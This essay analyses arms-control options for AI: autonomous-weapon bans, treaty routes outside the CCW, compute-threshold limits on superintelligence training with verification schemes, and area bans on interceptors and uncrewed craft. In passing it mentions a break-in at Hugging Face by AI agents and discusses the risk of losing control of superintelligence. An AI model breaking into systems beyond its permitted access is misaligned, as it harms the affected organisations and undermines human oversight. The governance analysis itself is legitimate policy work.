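The proposal looks less practical now than when Lamberth and Scharre published it in May 2023. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said drones account for most casualties in Ukraine. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, puts their share at 70 to 80 percent on both sides. Autonomy accounts for only a small part of these casualties, so armies would have to give up drones they depend on to prevent autonomous weapons they barely use. Ukraine would find the ban especially hard to accept, because cheap drones help it fight a larger army.

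A weight limit also wouldn't draw an exact boundary. Soldiers can turn an unarmed drone into a weapon by attaching an explosive, and CSIS finds that Russian makers quickly adapt one design for scouting, carrying supplies or attacking. To close this gap, the ban would have to include unarmed military drones, and perhaps civilian ones that can carry a few kilograms. Production is also hard to monitor. Russia's Molniya, the type used in Zaporizhzhia, is one of a group of projects that civilian engineers and volunteers began in "garage" workshops before the state paid for mass production.

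Controls on chips would not solve the problem either. The Jetson Orin is a civilian computer for robots, and Nvidia says it does not sell the product in Russia but cannot trace every unit that passes through resellers. A compute limit low enough to stop such a drone would also stop many harmless machines.

Of the three, the ban on weapons that target people best combines a usable boundary with little sacrifice by states. It would be hard to verify, and it would become harder to agree on if autonomous attacks on soldiers proved effective. The laser ban also lacks inspections, but armies had little reason to break it.

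### A treaty outside the CCW

Some campaigners now want to move negotiations out of the CCW. In The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), Løvold calls its consensus process "dysfunctional." The campaigners' usual model is the Oslo Process, which produced the ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo the following February, and in May 2008 more than 100 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. Governments that opposed a ban could stay away, so none could veto the treaty. The campaign against anti-personnel mines had taken a similar route in the 1990s.

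States could do the same for autonomous weapons, or ask the UN General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Either route would let the 100 or so governments that want binding rules write a clear ban without giving up its wording in overnight negotiations.

The main objection is that the treaty would not bind the states most likely to build autonomous weapons. Similarly, the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine never joined the ban on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used these munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success, even though it did not prevent the use of cluster munitions in Europe's largest war since 1945.

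Supporters reply that such a treaty can influence states that refuse to join by stigmatising the weapon. There is some evidence for this. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, when orders had fallen and the political climate made them hard to sell. But stigma works best when people can recognise the weapon. Unexploded cluster bombs were easily recognised and had killed and injured civilians for decades before the Oslo talks. The damage from a drone strike may not show whether the drone chose its own target or a soldier steered it.

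An autonomous-weapons treaty might also start with fewer important members than the cluster munitions ban, which Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined. In 2026 Britain and Japan reportedly resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and France and Germany would not insist on a fully binding protocol. Without these four countries, the treaty would mostly bind states that do not make advanced drones, though it could still keep some of those states from buying autonomous ones.

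Fear of falling behind could weaken the treaty later. A member bordering Russia would have to give up a weapon that Russia might use against it. Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025 for similar reasons.

Deen quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who thinks a new Oslo Process depends on whether the CCW makes progress in 2027 and 2028. Waiting would give the United States and Russia another chance to take part. At the conference, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued for compromise, saying that ending with no deal would be terrible.

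But if supporters wait, the ban may come too late to be preemptive. The cluster munitions talks took about 15 months after the first Oslo meeting. At that pace, talks that began only after the experts reported in 2028 would probably not produce a treaty before 2029 or 2030, and by then armies might regularly use drones that hunt people. An outside treaty could come sooner, but it would be preemptive mainly for its own members. The United States and Russia could still field the weapons first, and other states might then want them too.

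## Could the largest AI training runs be closed like a place?

The computer inside the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, and states could not keep track of every one under a treaty. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which have to be housed in a building. Some researchers therefore think a large training run, the computation that produces a model, is the part of AI most like Antarctica or orbit, because states could find it and agree to keep it closed.

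### Runs that fill a building

A training cluster is an industrial installation, as Daley points out. It needs power, cooling and fast connections between its chips. It also produces evidence during the run, before the model is finished. Outsiders can already estimate the size of such sites. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

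Some governments have already set thresholds based on the compute used to train a model. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that an American export framework set its threshold at 10²⁶. They expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

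These rules use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this use, with notification first and then tests of what the model can do. A ban on large runs would rely much more on the compute threshold, because any run above it would be illegal whatever the resulting model was like.

### The race for superintelligence

Companies already carry out large training runs, but a ban would still be preemptive because it would aim to prevent what future runs might produce. Nobody has built artificial superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but some people expect the first state to build it to dominate the others militarily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the advantage to that of nuclear weapons. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended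 a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop AI as generally capable as humans.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the military claim for the sake of argument and conclude that states should not race. For the claim to hold, they write, superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and stop a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating. But a rival that expected this would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. Even a state that won the race might lose control of the system, or the few people who controlled it could seize power at home.

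Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* should also hold back if

10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is at least 1/9. Verification could therefore be quite poor and still be good enough.

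The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government confident of controlling superintelligence might put that payoff above 10, and it would then do better to race whatever it expected its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation will therefore persuade only governments that share their view of the risks.

### The Institute's agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. To prevent this, its researchers drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition intended to include nearly all other states. The two countries would run its executive council, and each would have a veto.

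The draft limits training runs by the number of operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved techniques |
| Less than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

States would enforce these limits in several steps:

1. Police and intelligence agencies locate existing AI chips, using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They also track new chips from the factory.
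2. Owners move their chips into monitored facilities if they have a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors check whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones. At first they would need physical access, but tamper-resistant features in the chips might later do part of the work.
4. Governments ban research that would make general AI models more capable or help someone evade the monitoring. They check on this partly by interviewing researchers.
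5. The coalition denies chips to states that refuse to join and imposes sanctions on violators. If that fails, members may disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

People could go on using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." Inspectors could hardly test for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which removes the need to prove their purpose.

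The limit on unmonitored chips supports the main ban well, because 16 H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. It works less well for the lower limits, since the same chips could exceed the cap on further training in about five months and reach 10²² operations in two weeks. States would need other evidence, such as a whistleblower's report, to catch those violations.

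Finding the chips would be an enormous job. Broadcom, one of several suppliers, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for 125,000 clusters of the largest size that the agreement would leave unmonitored. Inspecting only the leading AI companies would not be enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

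Unlike the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, the agreement would also prohibit training runs of a size that companies already carry out. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so repeating either run would be illegal.

Scher and colleagues cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting before a danger exists, but that protocol lets states develop the weapon. They want a stricter rule because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, and a developer might create one by accident. They admit that their plan would sacrifice useful AI. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it, so they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

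Some AI developers reject the idea altogether. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China would last. He wants an immediate pause in research and development, followed by talks on an international slowdown, and names the Institute's agreement as one possible result.

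### Would a superintelligence project stand apart from other AI?

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general belongs in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, where arms control usually fails. But they think a superintelligence project would be different. It would need the very largest data centres, which states could tell apart from those used for most civilian AI. Because superintelligence would not exist yet, the economy could not depend on it. A state could also protect its secrets by keeping the chips that run military software out of the buildings it opened to inspectors.

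The claim about the economy is the weaker part. A company working towards superintelligence is likely to produce less capable models along the way, and it has a strong incentive to sell them. Businesses and armed forces would come to rely on products from the same laboratories and data centres that the treaty would restrict. The Manhattan Project had no customers while it was building the bomb, so stopping it would not have taken a product away from anyone.

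Katzke and Futerman's description would be more accurate for a secret state project, which might not release its intermediate models. But so far, companies have developed the leading models and sold successive versions along the way. A treaty could allow the models already on sale, as the Institute's draft does, but the companies and their customers would still lose the next ones.

Size is a better way to tell the projects apart, but it may stop working. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread a run over many sites, or if better algorithms made the necessary runs much smaller. Ordinary data centres are also growing. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so an unusually large cluster may be an ordinary size two years later.

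### Declaring runs instead of banning them

States could keep large runs legal but require notice of them. In August 2026 Daley described a possible deal in which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above an agreed amount of compute and let a joint technical body monitor it. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and the joint body would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. The Antarctic Treaty also requires advance notice of military personnel.

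The deal would make it harder for either country to surprise the other, though it would not prevent superintelligence. It would also require far less of governments than the Institute's agreement, since both countries could go on developing AI.

Better analysis could make even this modest deal harder to reach. Suppose each company reported only how many chips it had used each week. A rival might use the totals to work out how often the company ran experiments, and the gaps to work out how often its equipment failed. With satellite images, power consumption data and job advertisements, the rival might also guess when the next model was due. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces the access a monitor needs, but it also reduces the access the other side can safely give. If the safe amount falls faster than the amount needed, the range of acceptable deals shrinks.

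Daley expects domestic politics to make this worse. If one government withholds information for fear of spying, opponents of the deal in the other country can use the remaining doubts to demand more inspections, which increase that fear. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban similarly pointed out that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but they could assume the best conditions for cheating. Opponents of an AI deal could point to training runs split among several companies or countries.

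This account of how talks might fail is plausible, but Daley does not measure which would fall faster, the access needed or the access that is safe. The experiments he cites reduced leaks of information in six narrow verification tasks. That is encouraging, but it is far from a test against a hostile state. He wants the two countries to begin joint technical tests before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades on such work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and he thinks there will not be that much time for AI.

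### How quickly would a threshold go out of date?

A parallel of latitude stays in place, but a limit on compute weakens as developers learn to do more with less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They then looked at families of models with the same training methods, to see how much capability rises with compute alone, and attributed the remaining progress to better methods. If capability rises by *k* for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and better methods add Δ*b* a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

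exp(Δ*b*/*k*) = exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, matching a model trained with *F* operations today takes *F*/36 operations after two years and *F*/216 after three. The table applies this rate to the Institute's limit of 10²⁴ operations. It also shows the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assumed based on earlier research, and a ninefold rate that Ho and colleagues found with a different measure.

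| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after two years | Needed after three years | Time until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| Ninefold | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.1 years |

If the fall is sixfold a year, a developer could therefore do the work of today's banned run without approval or monitoring less than three years from now. That work would take 16 unmonitored H100s four years today, about six weeks in two years' time and about one week in three years' time.

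The leading models may also be closer to the limit than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If the compute required falls sixfold each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The last figure is below the threshold for the Institute's ban, although the run would still need approval.

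backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶, and that much depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Both points are fair, but neither stops the amount from falling.

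Regulators can lower the compute limit as methods improve. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. At the sixfold rate, that tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress. The Institute's draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, and the change can stand for up to 30 days before the council must approve it. But each reduction covers more companies and smaller clusters, and the limit would eventually cover ordinary computers.

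The sixfold figure is a central estimate. Ho and colleagues used three model families, and their results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally for runs of every size. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones, so the small runs at the bottom of the table may produce less capable models than the calculation implies.

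Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimate covers progress from all causes, including larger training runs, so it does not mean that efficiency is improving twice as fast.

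### Limiting the research

The Institute's ban on research is meant to stop this decline. Scher and colleagues say that such a ban would normally be a bad idea but is necessary here, because a limit on compute alone would let AI improve through better algorithms. They also worry about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed to about a seventh.

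Research resembles a place much less than a training run does. A new algorithm can begin as one person's idea, and a researcher can test a small version on a few chips. The draft's main advantage is that relatively few people can do this work, perhaps tens of thousands at most. But a government could secretly employ some of them, and interviews would work poorly in a country where talking to inspectors was dangerous.

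Controlling the compute that researchers use may be easier than controlling their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the amount a company uses for research. In this model, cutting research compute to a tenth while keeping the same staff would slow progress by about 65 percent. A limit on the size of single runs would leave most of this compute unrestricted, since a company could run thousands of small experiments that each stay under the limit.

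Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of a company's total computing power that can go to making models more capable. Companies would disclose what they use all their chips for, and auditors would check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, which they consider too little without a lasting agreement. Their plan also depends on auditors being able to tell one use of a chip from another. An auditor could see that a cluster was busy but might still have to take the company's word that an experiment was about safety.

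### After the training run

Developers can also improve a model's results without retraining it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and more computation at that stage can produce better results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of the best models began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The timing does not show how much of the speedup came from computation during use, but Daley expects such computation to add new capabilities that a limit on training would miss.

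Scher and colleagues accept that once a model is dangerous to run, states would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures. They would rather stop development before anyone trains such a model. Monitoring use would bring inspectors into the data centres that businesses and armed forces rely on every day, where the owners have the most to hide.

Another problem is that AI models can be copied. A developer could send a model's weights to many other sites before anyone discovered the training run, and closing the data centre would not remove those copies. A nuclear weapon in orbit, by contrast, remains a single weapon that other states can track.

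For this reason, Daley thinks inspectors get no warning if they discover a banned run only after someone has copied the model. He wants chips to report their use during training, with quick inspections if the reports look wrong and penalties agreed in advance. That would give governments a chance to stop a run, but it would also give a rival a nearly continuous view of how a laboratory works.

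## Could AI weapons be banned from particular places?

States could agree to ban AI weapons from a particular area, even though they cannot recall every copy of a trained model. Armies and companies could continue developing AI as long as they kept AI weapons out of that area. Such weapons are already illegal in a few places.

### What the old treaties cover

The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed apply to weapons regardless of what controls them. A nuclear weapon in orbit is illegal whether a general or a program would decide when to use it. The treaties also prohibit states from testing an armed robot on the Moon or keeping armed drones at an Antarctic research station.

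The treaties leave the same gaps for AI weapons as for other weapons. Conventional weapons are legal in orbit. Armed uncrewed submarines are legal at sea and are allowed to carry nuclear warheads, because the Seabed Treaty covers only weapons placed on the ocean floor.

The main gap in the Antarctic ban is equipment that has both scientific and military uses. In 2022 the University of Gothenburg's autonomous submarine, Ran, mapped the underside of the Dotson Ice Shelf. Ran was a Hugin, a type of vehicle that navies use to hunt for mines. The survey was ordinary science, but a navy could send the same vehicle along the same route to learn where its submarines might hide. Inspectors may visit any Antarctic station, but they would find the same vehicle whether the survey was scientific or military.

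### Interceptors in orbit

The gap in orbit matters most now. Golden Dome, an American missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to include hundreds or thousands of interceptors in space. Each would leave its satellite and collide with an enemy missile, which makes it a conventional weapon.

No space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, are in service. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), 12 contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The Pentagon expects Golden Dome to cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a shield against every kind of missile attack would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Congress may not provide all the money.

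China may have tested a space-based interceptor before the United States. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile in late October, but Reuters could not establish whether it hit (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that no American test in orbit was publicly known by 4 December.

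Other weapons are already in orbit. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" but refused to describe them, as Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *Meink*. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested he might mean jammers. A ban on all weapons in orbit would therefore come too late to be preemptive, but a ban on interceptors could still be preemptive.

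Interceptors would probably depend heavily on automated decisions. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior American officers see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) explains that an interceptor can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning, and only if its satellite is close enough. In a large attack, software would have to assign interceptors to hundreds of missiles within seconds, leaving no time for a person to approve each shot.

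Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and work in the industry that hopes to build it, so they have an interest in more spending on this software. But the time limit depends on how long a missile's engine burns, which more spending can't change. They quote the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, as saying that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates. The same interceptor could need a person's approval one day and attack on its own the next, with no physical change. A ban on only autonomous interceptors would have the same problem as a ban on drones with a removable approval step.

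Outsiders might not recognise the weapon. Chinese state media described Shiyan-33 as a satellite for scientific experiments. According to *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026), satellite watchers missed the October test and looked closely only after Reuters reported it. The tracking company LeoLabs then found minor signs of unusual behaviour on two dates but could not link them to a weapons test. Trevithick adds that commercial photographs show no clear launching system, and that an interceptor built for a vacuum need not look like a missile. Governments can see more than outsiders can. Reuters's sources said American officials had identified the satellite as a weapon, though the sources did not explain how.

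In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space, which they revised in 2014. It would have covered interceptors whether a person or an AI controlled them. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the treaty did not cover ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. If the reports about Shiyan-33 are right, China has since tested a type of weapon that its own draft would have banned from orbit.

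A complete missile shield would be much easier to see than one test satellite. Samson told Reuters that covering any place on Earth would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors", because the planet turns beneath them. A ban on interceptors could therefore prevent a global shield fairly reliably. It would be much less reliable at preventing the deployment of a few interceptors meant for attacking satellites, which American officials also fear.

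### Poseidon and armed craft at sea

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, probably more than 20 metres long, designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin announced it in 2018, and Russian state media reported in January 2023 that a factory had made the first ones. In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the torpedo had run on its reactor. A few days later Russia launched the Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry Poseidon. The torpedo was apparently still being tested at that point.

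Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which travels thousands of kilometres at depth, has to steer itself. Russia has published little about the software, but officers would presumably choose the target, such as a port, before launch. If so, Poseidon does not select its own target, and most definitions of an autonomous weapon would exclude it.

The Seabed Treaty would matter only if Russia left a Poseidon waiting on the ocean floor. Other states could then argue that Russia had emplaced a nuclear weapon there, but Russia could invoke the exemption the United States claimed for submarines resting on the bottom.

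Smaller armed craft are already in use. Ukraine has sunk several Russian warships with remotely piloted boats and helped drive the Russian fleet from the western Black Sea. In December 2025 it said an underwater drone had hit a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, though Russia denied any damage. Ukraine has few warships, so a ban on armed uncrewed craft in the Black Sea would hurt it far more than Russia.

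### Limits on each attack

Diplomats working on autonomous weapons have discussed a different kind of area limit. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed two bans on autonomous weapons and recommended limits on those that would remain legal. States would restrict how long such a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, and would use it only where there are no civilians. The CCW's group of experts listed limits on duration, area and scale in its 2023 report, and its May 2025 draft text contained similar ones. The group could include them in the instrument it is now drafting.

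Under the Red Cross's limits, an autonomous weapon could operate inside an area that a commander chooses for each attack, whereas the Antarctic Treaty keeps weapons out of a fixed area. The limits are meant to keep the commander's knowledge accurate. A commander may know that a small area contains an enemy radar and no civilians, but cannot know this about a whole province for a whole day.

Limiting time matters even more than it might seem. A drone that flies at speed *v* for time *t* can reach any point in an area of

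π(*vt*)²

A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for two hours could attack anywhere in an area of about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Greece. With ten minutes of flight, it could reach about 870 square kilometres, or 1/144 of that area, because the area is proportional to the square of the flight time.

Other states could see where the weapon struck but not the area its owner had set for it. The limit would usually be a list of coordinates in the software, which the owner could change before the next flight. Jamming could also mislead a drone about its position, so that it attacked outside the area while its software registered no error. A small battery would limit the drone's range more dependably, because neither a software update nor jamming can make it last longer. Armies that want to search for targets far behind the front would object to a range limit they could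 not extend.

These limits suit commanders who want to keep control of their own weapons, but they are less useful to a rival who wants proof that those weapons are not nearby.

### Inspections at ports and in zones

An agreement can also limit what inspectors see by confining them to particular places. Vaynman and Volpe give two examples, the Korean Armistice of 1953 and the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. Both restricted ordinary weapons such as aircraft and tanks. These are easy to recognise but also easy to move, so the parties wanted inspections, though neither agreement opened a whole country to inspectors.

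The Korean Armistice let each side replace worn-out weapons one for one but not add to them. Replacements could enter only through ten designated ports, five on each side, where inspectors from four neutral countries watched. The inspectors learned what came in but little about the forces elsewhere. Weapons could still enter by other routes. The American-led UN Command accused North Korea of bringing in undeclared combat aircraft and obstructing the inspectors. The Command made the inspectors leave the southern ports in 1956, and a year later it stopped observing the limit on new weapons.

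The Egypt–Israel treaty divides the Sinai peninsula into three zones and adds a fourth on the Israeli side of the border. Egypt may keep up to 230 tanks in the zone nearest the Suez Canal but none in the zone next to Israel, and Israel may keep none in its own zone. International observers check at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either government asks. They count what is in the zones, so they do not need to visit a tank factory or a headquarters elsewhere. The arrangement has lasted for more than four decades, partly because the two governments can adjust it, as they did when Israel agreed to let Egypt send heavier forces into Sinai against insurgents.

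A similar zone could work for armed drones or boats. Observers would look for the craft, so a state would not have to show anyone its software or the laboratories that wrote it. This would avoid much of the conflict between detecting violations and keeping secrets.

The port inspections in Korea would be a poor model for controlling software. Inspectors could count drones as they arrived, but a software update can reach a drone by radio without passing through a port. Long-range drones could also stay outside the zone until a war began and then fly in, bypassing the inspectors as the undeclared aircraft in Korea allegedly did.

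### All uncrewed craft, or only autonomous ones?

A treaty could ban all armed uncrewed craft from an area, or only those that select and attack targets by themselves. Both bans would have the same boundary, but they do very differently on the four tests.

| Test | All armed uncrewed craft | Autonomous ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Clear, apart from hidden weapons and craft that can sail with or without a crew | Also needs a definition of autonomy |
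| Visibility | Fair on land and on the surface of the sea, poor underwater and in orbit | Poor almost everywhere |
| Presence | Some armed forces depend on remotely piloted craft | Few armed forces depend on autonomous ones |
| Deployment | The craft crosses the line | Possibly a change of settings inside the area |

The narrower ban would restrict armed forces less, but an observer could rarely tell whether a state was complying. For example, a patrol might find an armed boat with nobody aboard. Radio signals from the boat could mean that an operator is steering it or only that it is reporting its position, while a silent boat could be choosing its own targets or waiting for orders. Encryption would hide the content of any signals, and the boat could switch between human and autonomous control while the patrol watched.

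Autonomy is easier to infer underwater. An uncrewed submarine far from its mother ship, with no cable, cannot receive continuous instructions by radio, so it must at least be steering itself. But it is also much harder to find than a boat on the surface.

Under the broader ban, the patrol would not have to know who or what controlled the boat. Lamberth and Scharre's ban on all armed small drones has the same advantage, but an area limit would restrict states less, because they could keep their remotely piloted craft and use them everywhere else. Both versions would also allow automatic guns such as Phalanx, because those are on crewed ships.

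The broader ban would require the parties to tell which craft are armed, and a survey boat with explosives inside its hull may look like any other survey boat. The parties could require advance notice of every uncrewed craft in the area and let observers board or scan it. That would be tolerable in a quiet border zone but a heavy burden in waters where many fishing boats, energy companies and researchers operate.

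The width of the area determines how much warning the ban provides. If two rivals kept armed uncrewed boats 20 kilometres away from a disputed island, a boat travelling at 40 knots could reach it in about 16 minutes. A crew might use that time to contact the other side or prepare a defence. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would take about half as long. A wider zone gives more warning but covers more of the coast, traffic and military bases that states already rely on.

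A regional ban would make little sense in orbit, because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and passes over many countries. States would have to keep interceptors out of every orbit where they could be useful.

The broader version looks better for areas where the parties have not yet sent armed uncrewed craft, or where such craft matter little. In the Black Sea, it would require Ukraine to give up too much, while the narrower version would require Russia and Ukraine to rely on each other's word that they were complying.

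### Rules for meetings at sea

Navies that refuse to keep uncrewed ships out of an area could still agree on how those ships behave when they meet other vessels. Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed and autonomous vessels, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. They consider it one of the easier steps because navies would give up very little and might get used to cooperating.

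The 1972 agreement followed years of dangerous encounters. In May 1967, for example, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies agreed to keep their ships clear of each other, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and to signal their intentions. Their officers also met every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or close any waters to them.

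Most of these rules could apply to a ship without a crew. Its software would have to keep the ship at a safe distance from others, recognise standard signals and avoid pointing weapons at others. Lamberth and Scharre note that several agreements already cover crewed ships, including the international collision regulations and a code for unplanned encounters at sea, so governments could update one of those instead of writing a new one.

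A new agreement would also have to deal with cases that hardly arose in 1972. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew took an American underwater drone from the sea near the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. Such seizures may be more tempting because nobody is aboard to object or get hurt. Governments would have to decide whether an armed drone may use force against a crew trying to seize it, and whom a captain should contact when a drone behaves dangerously.

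They could also require a ship to show when software is in control. Ships already use special lights to warn others that they cannot manoeuvre normally. A navy could display the wrong light, but in peacetime it would gain little by confusing a crew that was trying to avoid a collision. It would have much more to gain before a surprise attack, so the light would then be no more reliable than the navy's word.
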